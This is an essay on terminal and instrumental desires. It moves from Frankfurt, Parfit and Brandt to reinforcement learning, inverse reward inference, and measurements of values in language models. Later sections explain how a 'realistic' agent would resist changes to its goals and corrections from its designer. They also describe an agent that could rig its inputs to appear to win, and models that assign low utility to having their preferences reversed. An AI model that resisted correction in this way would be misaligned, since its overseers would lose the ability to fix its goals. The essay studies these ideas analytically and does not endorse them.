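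Second-order desires can also conflict. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters describes Sharon, who is addicted to marijuana. Her addiction makes her want to keep wanting it, but she also wants to stop wanting it, and she enters a rehabilitation programme. The professor might likewise be fond of his bad taste on some days and refuse the pill then, although his desire to watch the show would be the same.

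The pill may be better suited to finding out what people *care* about in Frankfurt's sense. MacIver (2025) illustrates Frankfurt's distinction between caring and desiring with a bored person who may want to watch a film to relieve the boredom without particularly caring about the film. In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt says that someone who cares about a thing is committed to her desire for it and wants to go on desiring it, while someone who merely desires it may be indifferent to losing the desire, or even glad. If that is right, asking people whether they would take the pill is a fairly direct way to find out whether they care about films. But a person can want something for its own sake without caring about it, as when someone would like an ice cream but doesn't mind finding the kiosk shut.

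Parfit uses an imagined drug to consider whether we should ignore desires people would rather not have when we ask what is good for them. Someone makes you an addict, so you wake each morning with a very strong desire for an injection. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful, and you have ample supplies, but going without it for more than an hour would hurt a great deal. If fulfilling any strong desire were good for you, you would now be better off, since you fulfil one every morning. Parfit finds this implausible, and most people would agree with him and prefer never to have become addicted.

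However, the proposal to ignore unwelcome desires fails when a person is in great pain. He intensely wants not to be in that state, and he would prefer not to have this desire, since the state wouldn't be painful if he didn't dislike it. He would surely take a pill that removed his aversion to the feeling. But this doesn't show that the pain isn't bad for him, or that he wanted relief only as a means. A defender of the pill test can answer that this pill gives the man what he wanted, because his pain ends when his aversion does, whereas the viewer's pill gives her no episodes. That is a fair answer, but it makes the test depend on *why* she is glad to lose the desire, which the test was meant to establish.

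### Losing a taste by learning something

People more often lose a taste by finding something out. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed using this to criticise desires. In his procedure, *cognitive psychotherapy*, a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and sees which of her desires survive. Only the facts may influence her, so nobody may praise, scold or reward her, or use loaded words such as "trashy". Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this procedure or if the procedure would produce it.

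Suppose the viewer loves a series that she believes portrays police work accurately. She learns that it is mostly nonsense, keeps this in mind while she watches, and finds after a month that she no longer wants to see it. On Brandt's view, her desire was irrational. If the desire had survived, a pill that removed it would have removed a rational desire.

A desire that facts can remove may still have been a desire for something for its own sake. Brandt applied his procedure to such desires because people pick up many of them by association or from an unusual experience. A boy whose first film terrified him may dislike cinemas for years without expecting anything bad to happen in them. He may lose this dislike if he reflects on how unusual that experience was.

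Parfit's discussion of past desires suggests a better way to compare facts with pills. He distinguishes losing a desire because you change your mind about what is worth wanting from simply losing it. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. A pill would also remove the teacher's desire without changing his mind. He could still say afterwards that films are a fine thing, but that he no longer feels like watching any. He would have changed his mind if he had come to think that films were a waste of time.

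This explains why a film lover may refuse the pill yet be willing to listen to a friend who thinks films are worthless. She doesn't want to lose the taste for no reason, but she would like to hear a good reason if there is one. People treat their beliefs in much the same way. They would refuse a drug that made them atheists or believers, but they would consider an argument.

Some facts, however, can remove a desire much as a pill would. Suppose a man who loves horror films learns to picture the crew standing just out of shot. After a few weeks, the films no longer frighten him and he loses interest. Everything he pictured was true, and he pictured it vividly, so on Brandt's account his desire was irrational. But the crew's presence gave him no reason to stop enjoying horror films, since he had always known that people made them. Brandt could reply that the crew is irrelevant to whether the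 man should watch, but Brandt wanted a fact's relevance to depend on its effect on desire. If we must already know which facts are reasons, we can't use his procedure to find out.

### Judging by the desires before or after

Pills and arguments both change the person who will live with the result. Suppose the viewer can keep her taste for films or swap it for a taste for chess. Her taste would affect both how she spends her evenings and how she rates them.

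| | Rated by someone who loves films | Rated by someone who loves chess |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings of films | 8 | 3 |
| Evenings of chess | 2 | 9 |

*The Desire Machine* considers two ways to decide. The first is to judge the change by the desires she has before it. Films then get 8 and chess gets 2, so she should refuse. But if she had started out loving chess, she should have kept chess under the same rule, by 9 to 3. The rule almost always favours the desires a person already has. *The Desire Machine* objects that it would make nearly every change of desire irrational, including those that come with growing up. For example, a five-year-old who wants to be an astronaut would be right to resist losing that desire.

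The second way is to judge by the desires she has afterwards. She would rate evenings of films 8 if she remained a film lover and evenings of chess 9 if she became a chess player, so she should swap. The 2 and the 3 don't count. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* reaches a similar conclusion about what is good for a person: what matters is how she feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about it had she never led it.

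Parfit shows why a theory has to cover the alternative a person does not choose. In his example, he could stay at home and read *King Lear* or go to a party, and he would be glad afterwards whichever he did. If being glad showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. Parfit therefore compares the strength of the two preferences. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but extremely glad to have read *King Lear*, reading gives him the better evening.

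Parfit's account of ideals complicates the comparison. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity and risk, and predicts that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If these are mere preferences, he would be prudent to keep his options open. But if he thinks his future values are contemptible, Parfit argues, he cannot rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. Most tastes in entertainment are mere preferences, and the viewer would be sensible not to throw away her chess set. But someone who believes that cinema is a great art, and that coming to prefer reality shows would be a decline, has a reason to resist the change that someone who just likes films lacks.

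Desires that a person has already lost raise the same question. When Brandt's son was six, he wanted to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Hardly anybody thinks that at fifty he has a reason to go just because he wanted to at six. There is no puzzle if the boy wanted the ride only on the condition that he would still want it at fifty. But Parfit's wish to be a poet had no such condition, and he finds it hard to believe that it gives him a reason to write poems now. H. E. Baber holds that fulfilling a past unconditional desire can add to a person's well-being. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford presentation, argues that theorists who explain well-being by desire have to reject her view.

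### The desire machine

If we should judge by the desires people have afterwards, they should acquire desires that are easy to satisfy. *The Desire Machine* compares wanting to go to Mars with wanting to take up woodworking, which this rule favours because it is far easier. A desire for what has already happened is easier still to satisfy. This leads to the machine in the title, which performs minor neurosurgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens. She is never frustrated again, but she also has no motive to change anything, so she sinks into lethargy.

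Nozick's experience machine gives a person the illusion that her desires are satisfied. The desire machine changes her desires to match what she actually gets, which makes it a problem for desire-fulfillment theory. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, states the simplest form of this theory as the claim that getting what we want is what is good in itself for us. Someone who accepts the theory can turn down the experience machine because it doesn't actually satisfy people's desires. The desire machine does satisfy them, so the theory implies that entering it would be good for us. *The Desire Machine* treats this implication as clearly wrong.

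Richard Arneson had earlier imagined a pill that would replace his love of his wife, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking with desires for a few undemanding things, such as watching television. These desires are easy to satisfy, so he would get more of what he wanted over his lifetime. John Rawls called people "bare persons" if they would drop any attachment whenever a different one promised more satisfaction. The objection to Arneson's pill concerns what he would give up, so it would not apply to a man who started watching television while keeping his marriage and his mountain biking.

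One reply to the desire machine is to require that changes of desire be coherent. A person should not want a thing and its opposite, should not want what she knows to be impossible, and should not want something while wanting not to want it. On this view, a change is rational if it makes her desires fit together better and grows out of the ones she has. Entering the machine would be far too large a change. *The Desire Machine* raises three objections:

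- When we make our *beliefs* coherent, observation keeps supplying new information that they have to fit. It is unclear what could do this for desires. Dorsey suggests people's judgments about lives they have actually lived, but someone in the desire machine would judge her life to be excellent, and each person has lived only one life.
- Coherence does not justify the changes we approve of. An adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's. The standard is also too easy to meet, since someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires.
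- Coherence could show only that a person ought not to *enter* the machine. It leaves her better off inside, since more of her desires are satisfied there, and it is strange to say that she ought, for her own sake, to refuse something that would make her better off.

The first half of the second objection is weaker than it looks, because people grow from five to thirty-five gradually, and a defender of coherence can say that each small step was a coherent extension of the last. But this reply would also allow a slower version of the machine, which might change one small desire a week, so that the viewer came to like first the adverts, then the weather, and eventually everything.

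Coherence is also little help to a viewer who wishes she did not want to watch. She could remove the conflict between her desire and her wish by taking the pill or by accepting her taste, and coherence alone gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

*The Desire Machine* proposes instead that desires, like other attitudes, can be *fitting* or unfitting. Fear is fitting if its object could harm you, and admiration is fitting if its object is admirable. A desire represents its object as good, so it is fitting if the object is desirable. The more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it adds to the person's well-being. In the machine she would come to want every injustice that occurs and never want to change anything, and such desires are not fitting. What is desirable can differ between individuals, so it can be fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner to want it.

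The paper claims that once we adjust for fit, the machine leaves a person worse off, but this depends on the numbers. Suppose all desires are equally strong, an ordinary life contains 60 satisfied desires with an average fit of 0.9, and a life after the machine contains 200 with an average fit of 0.2. The ordinary life scores 54 and the other scores 40. But someone who wants everything that happens has far more than 200 desires, and with 300 at the same average fit she would already score 60. Many of her desires would also be fitting, since plenty of good things happen. For the paper's claim to hold, unfitting desires would have to count for nothing or count against her, and something would also have to stop a huge number of slightly fitting desires from adding up.

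If fit does matter, whether the viewer would lose anything by taking the pill depends partly on whether films are worth wanting. A gripping plot and good jokes seem worth wanting, in moderation, whether or not she would mind losing the desire for them.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to decide without first settling what is worth wanting. A person should give some weight to the values of each of her past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. In a simple version with only a present and a future self, both selves rate the viewer's evenings 8 if she keeps her taste for films. If she swaps it for a taste for chess, her present self rates them 2 and her future self rates them 9. With equal weights, the swap scores 5.5 against 8 for keeping her taste, so she should refuse. She should accept only if her present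 self has less than one seventh of the weight.

This avoids both extremes, because a person can outgrow her desires without having to accept every change that would please her afterwards. But someone has to choose the weights, and the ratings have to be on one scale for the sums to mean anything. Weighting also doesn't rule out the desire machine altogether. If the viewer now rates life after the machine at 1, and her future self would rate it at 16, the average with equal weights is 8.5, and she should enter.

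## What the distinction does in a goal-directed agent

Nobody has a list of the viewer's terminal values, but a programmer can write one for an artificial agent. In *reinforcement learning*, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error, the list takes the form of a *reward function*, which gives a number to what happens at each step. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. We can therefore describe two agents with different ends and ask whether someone who only watched them could tell which was which. (In practice, an agent that trains on one reward may end up pursuing something else. The agents below maximise exactly the reward they have.)

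### Reward and value

*Reward* is what the agent receives immediately for a step, while *value* is that reward plus the discounted reward the agent can expect later. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, written γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 when it is one step away and 0.81 when two steps away.

The *Bellman equation* connects reward and value:

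V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here s is the agent's present state, a is an action, R is the reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to the state s′. The value of a state is therefore the reward for the best action, plus γ times the average value of the states that action may lead to. Reward corresponds to terminal value, and the term after the plus sign corresponds to instrumental value. In Yudkowsky's decision model, being in the car was useful only for getting chocolate, so here it would have a reward of 0 and a value above 0.

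Suppose an agent can spend an evening watching a film or doing chores. Chores give an immediate reward of 0.5 and lead to nothing further. Agent A gets a reward of 1 for watching the film. Agent B gets no reward for watching it, but the film leaves B rested, and being rested gives a reward of 1.11 at the next step.

- A's value for the film: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- B's value for the film: 0 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 (0.999, to be exact)

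Both agents watch the film, A as an end and B only as a means. Both would switch to chores if chores earned 1.2, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by varying what chores earn.

Now suppose a new neighbour takes up the drums, so that a film no longer leaves anyone rested.

| | Film, for A | Film, for B | Chores, for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films bring rest | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Films no longer bring rest | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

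A still watches and B does the chores. B may take a while to change, because an agent that has learned its values by trial and error keeps the old ones until experience corrects them. For a few evenings B would behave like the viewer who kept watching Danish television after her teacher told her it was useless.

Mixed motives also fit the equation. Agent C earns 0.4 for watching and 0.67 for being rested, so its value for the film is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.67, which is again about 1. When the drumming starts, the value drops to the 0.4 it earns for watching, and C does the chores. If the observer then lowers the reward for chores to 0.3, C goes back to the film. The observer can work out how much of the film's value was terminal by finding the chore reward at which C switches.

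### Moving reward without changing behaviour

There is a general way to construct pairs like agents A and B. It comes from work on *reward shaping*, in which designers give an agent extra rewards as hints. Klassen (2016) explains in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent learns with the modified rewards and then applies what it has learned to the original task, with varying results. For example, a robot that gets a small reward for every step towards a shop, and loses nothing for a step back, may keep walking back and forth outside instead of going in.

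Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so that it gains by moving to a state with a high potential and pays when it leaves. Over a whole course of events that starts in s₀, the extra rewards add up to

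[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. As long as the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the final term to zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot choose its starting state, so the extra rewards change the total for every plan by the same amount. The whole ranking of plans therefore stays the same, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

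We can turn B's rewards into A's by giving the rested state a potential of 1.11 and every other state a potential of 0.

- Watching the film used to earn B nothing. It now earns 0 + 0.9 × 1.11 − 0 = 1.
- Being rested used to earn 1.11. It now earns 1.11 + 0 − 1.11 = 0.

Because the designer can choose any potentials, every agent has countless counterparts that behave the same way but receive rewards at different points. No amount of observation in a single environment can therefore show which states an agent values terminally.

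In an extreme case, the potential of each state is its value to B, which is 1 for the start of the evening, 1.11 for being rested and 0 for anything after that. Watching the film now earns 0 + 0.9 × 1.11 − 1 = 0, chores earn 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, and being rested earns 1.11 − 1.11 = 0. The best action always earns 0 and any worse action earns less, so an agent with these rewards doesn't need to look ahead. It would watch the film only to avoid the penalty for doing chores, and an observer could not tell it apart from B, which watches for the sake of tomorrow.

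Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with value estimates based on the same potentials. The two make the same updates as they learn, and under a broad range of policies they behave indistinguishably. So an agent that gets extra reward for watching films may act just like one that started with a high estimate of their value.

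The result concerns what an observer can find out about A and B without reading their code. It doesn't confirm Ngo's doubts about whether any goals are terminal, because A and B have different rewards, and anyone who reads the code can see which of them is rewarded for the film.

### What other environments reveal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Which of the possible reward functions is right matters when the surroundings change, as they did when the neighbour bought drums, but not if someone only wants to imitate the agent in the same surroundings.

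Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated two kinds of uncertainty about an agent's rewards. The first is only a matter of units, since doubling every reward or adding 1 to the reward in every state never changes what the agent does. The second exists because the observer has not yet seen the agent in a situation that would help tell its possible rewards apart.

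They illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. x may be the only square with a reward, or another square, y, may have a smaller reward, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. The agent's behaviour in the first maze fits both explanations. By moving the walls, the experimenter can find out that y has a reward too, and that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

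If the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, a simple procedure finds all the rewards:

1. Offer the agent a choice between pairs of states, many pairs at once. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent either stay there or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst.
3. Adjust the odds of the gamble until the agent is indifferent. The odds then show where the state lies between the worst and the best.

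The gamble is the one in the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Because each round halves the remaining uncertainty, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. (The procedure cannot rule out an agent that has the same reward everywhere. Such an agent doesn't care what it does, so it might happen to act like any other.)

Amin and Singh admit that no real experimenter has this much power, so they also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square earned the agent 10, five squares earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. With a single maze, the largest error averaged more than 5 even for the best of the many methods they tried, which is too large to tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 0. They report that it was effective to choose one maze after another to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

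Shaping leaves the best plan unchanged in every environment, but cutting the link between films and rest still separates A from B. This is because A earns its reward for watching the film, whereas the shaped version of B earns the same amount for becoming rested. While films brought rest, nobody could tell those rewards apart. Once films stopped bringing rest, watching one earned the shaped version of B nothing, so it would do chores just as B did. A change of environment can therefore show that B seeks rest and has no interest in films, but not whether B earns 1 on becoming rested or 1.11 a step later. Amin and Singh avoid this remaining uncertainty by assuming that rewards belong to states and never to moves between them.

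Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that usually take the better action but sometimes take a worse one. Such agents reveal more than agents that always take the best action, because the frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the alternatives. Even so, an observer can pick any value for each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the behaviour. With three states and two actions, for example, there are six rewards to infer but only three independent frequencies, one for each state, so three numbers remain free. Cao and colleagues add that many methods of inferring rewards tacitly assume a short-sighted agent, which values each action only for its immediate reward.

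They prove that the rewards become known, up to a constant, if the observer sees the agent in two sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. For example, if the discount factor γ falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the film is still worth 1 to A, but B values it only for a later reward, so its value to B falls to 0.4 × 1.11 = 0.44. Chores earn 0.5, so B does the chores instead.

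*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to explain when two environments are too similar to settle which reward an agent has. This happens if one potential in the first environment and another in the second could turn the same reward into the same new reward. Moving the agent to a different flat where films are just as restful would not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) goes beyond Ng and colleagues by describing all the changes of reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to predict what the agent would want in a new one.

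These results make the tests of the viewer seem sensible. Asking whether she would still want the episode after a hot bath is a way of changing which actions lead to rest. But the theorems rely on an agent that knows its environment and acts accordingly, either always or with a known amount of randomness. The retired teacher who resolves each morning to write his history but watches a film each evening does not fit that description, so applying the theorems to him would probably lead an observer to infer the wrong rewards.

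### Why an agent might keep its goals

An agent with a terminal goal may have a reason to keep it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their own goals unless their designers counteract this tendency. An agent that wants people to watch films should expect them to watch fewer if it stops wanting this, so its current goal gives it a reason to avoid the change.

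Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this into mathematics and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A *realistic* agent foresees that a change of goals will change its later choices, and judges the results by its present utility function.
- An *ignorant* agent also judges by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now.
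- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by whatever utility function it will have at that moment.

(An agent that cares about enjoyment need not be hedonistic in this sense.) Suppose each agent has ten free evenings and two terminal goals, enjoyment and useful work. An evening with a film gives 3 units of enjoyment and an evening of work gives 2 units of work, so the agent plans ten films, for a total of 30. An engineer offers either to delete the goal of enjoyment or to install a new utility function that scores every evening at 10 whatever happens. With the goal deleted, the agent would work every evening. With the new function, it would have no reason to do anything, so suppose it sits idle.

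| | Keep both goals | Delete enjoyment | Score every evening at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Ignorant | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hedonistic | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The realistic agent refuses both offers. The ignorant agent is indifferent between them and might accept either by accident. The hedonistic agent takes the new utility function, rather like a person who enters the desire machine. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to the maximum. A hedonistic program uses the bug and loses interest in chess. A realistic program leaves the bug alone because it predicts that its later self would play badly.

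They prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. This improves on an earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which assumed that an agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues themselves describe part of their result as nearly tautological, since they measure an agent's success by its original utility function and the realistic agent is the one that maximises exactly that. Still, the proof is useful because it brings out what Omohundro's argument needs:

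1. The agent foresees how changing its goals would change what it does.
2. It judges the future by the goals it has now.
3. Its goals concern what happens in the world, and not which goals it will have.
4. The world does not respond to the change of goals itself.

Condition (4) can easily fail. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of criminal systems that agree to include respect for the law among their goals to stay out of prison. Similarly, the engineer might promise the agent with ten free evenings better tools if it gives up the goal of enjoyment. If those tools make an evening of work worth 4, the agent can expect 40 by its present standards and should accept. Enjoyment was a terminal goal until the agent gave it up. An agent's willingness to lose a goal is therefore no better evidence that the goal was instrumental than a person's willingness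 to take a pill.

People often fail the other conditions. The lawyer who went to the opera to impress his senior partner did not foresee that he would come to love it, so he never had the chance to resist, and he failed (1). Someone who gives weight to how her future self will rate her evenings fails (2). Desires conditional on their own persistence, like that of Parfit's moonlight swimmer, are exceptions to (3).

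People also differ from the realistic agent in that they are often willing to let their tastes change. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also want to stop exploring, because exploration usually means giving up something it currently values. A fifteen-year-old who reasoned like this would fix her taste in music for life, but most people at fifteen would rather find out what else there is to like. One could say they have a further goal, to enjoy whatever turns out to be worth enjoying, which stays the same while their opinions about music change. But probably not every change of taste follows from a goal the person already had.

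### An agent with enjoyment among its goals

Suppose a designer gives a realistic agent a term for enjoyment alongside its other goals. Omohundro's argument gives the agent less reason to keep this term than one might expect. If an evening of work gave 5 units instead of 2, the agent would work on all ten evenings with or without the term, so it would lose nothing by dropping it. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the agent's later choices will be as good by its original standards. The agent would have a reason to keep the term if the work might run out one day and leave an evening free.

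So an agent can have enjoyment as a terminal goal without ever watching a film, and one that watches films may lack that goal, as B does. To find out which kind they have built, designers can look at the agent's rewards, or at what it does when films serve no other purpose.

The designer's definition of enjoyment also matters. If enjoyment is a reading on an internal gauge, the agent has a reason to raise the reading without watching the film. The theorem does not rule this out because, as Everitt and colleagues stress, it covers only changes to the agent's utility function, not tampering with the information that the function takes as input. Their realistic chess program might still rig the board so that it appeared to win. A designer could try to prevent such tampering by making the goal *following this story and enjoying it*, which is closer to what the viewer wants but far harder to write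 down.

Goal preservation also has a drawback for the designer. If he mistakenly gave enjoyment too much weight and the agent watches films when it should be working, he will want to reduce the weight. The realistic agent would resist for the same reason that it refused the engineer. Researchers call an agent that accepts such corrections *corrigible*.

### Measuring the two kinds of value in language models

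Developers train the large language models behind today's chatbots on text and then on people's judgments of their answers, so no line of code lists the models' terminal values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what such models value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. In most of the experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the two options in both orders.

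They computed a utility for each outcome from the answers. They treated each utility as a bell curve instead of a single number, since models do not always give the same answer. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each curve has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time. The larger models had more consistent preferences. Among the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, like the viewer's preferences among the film, book and walk.

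To look for instrumental values, Mazeika and colleagues designed 20 scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states and probabilities linking them. They looked for rewards on the two final states that would account for the model's utilities for all four states. Suppose one starting state leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, starting states valued purely as means should be worth 0.7 and 0.2, the average reward each leads to. The researchers call the distance between these predictions and the model's actual utilities the *instrumentality loss*.

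The loss fell substantially as models got larger. As a check, the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with absurd ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, and the loss was much higher. They conclude that larger models value some outcomes as means to an end.

This method has one advantage over observing A and B. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the value of each state, but Cao and colleagues show that the rewards can be worked out from behaviour and values together. If a model's stated utilities really are its values, subtracting the value of what a starting state leads to from that state's utility would leave whatever the model values in the state for its own sake. A model that gave working hard a utility of 0.9, when the promotion accounted for only 0.7, would apparently value hard work itself.

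The check with absurd probabilities is weaker evidence than it first appears. An agent that values hard work only as a means to promotion should value it less on learning that it makes promotion unlikely. Its utilities would then fit the absurd probabilities too, and the loss would stay low. So if the models knew about the absurd probabilities, the high loss suggests that they failed to adjust. If they did not know, the check shows only that their utilities fit realistic probabilities better than absurd ones. That could happen because people write approvingly about both hard work and promotion, and a model that had picked up this approval would rate both highly without valuing one for the sake of the other.

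A better test would cut the link, as the drumming did. One could tell a model that a certain firm awards promotions by lottery, then check whether the utility it assigns to working hard there drops to that of taking it easy. Twenty scenarios are also rather few, and in each one two adjustable rewards are fitted to only four utilities, so a fairly good fit is easy to get. The newest models tested date from late 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

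The utilities themselves are open to doubt. When a model had no clear preference, it often chose the same letter regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question does not allow it, and they show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit the answers better. Their interpretation is reasonable, but a habit of answering "A" would average out in the same way. It is also unclear what it means for a system to prefer receiving a kayak when it cannot use one.

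The researchers also tested whether the utilities predict models' answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities are more than an artefact of the multiple-choice format. But it does not separate ends from means, since a model might save a painting for its beauty or for what it would fetch at auction, and the utility would be the same. The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, but this does not separate ends from means either, because they predicted only the total utility, without dividing it into reward and what comes later.

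Mazeika and colleagues also tested something close to goal preservation. If a model preferred less poverty to a gift of $10, for example, they described a future in which it had the opposite preference and computed the model's utility for that future. Larger models tended to give such futures lower utilities, especially when the original preference was strong, as Omohundro would predict. But a model might dislike the idea of any powerful system that prefers $10 to less poverty. Asking about the same reversal in another system would show whether the model objects to losing its own goals in particular. The researchers note that their result does not show that present-day models actively resist changes to their values.
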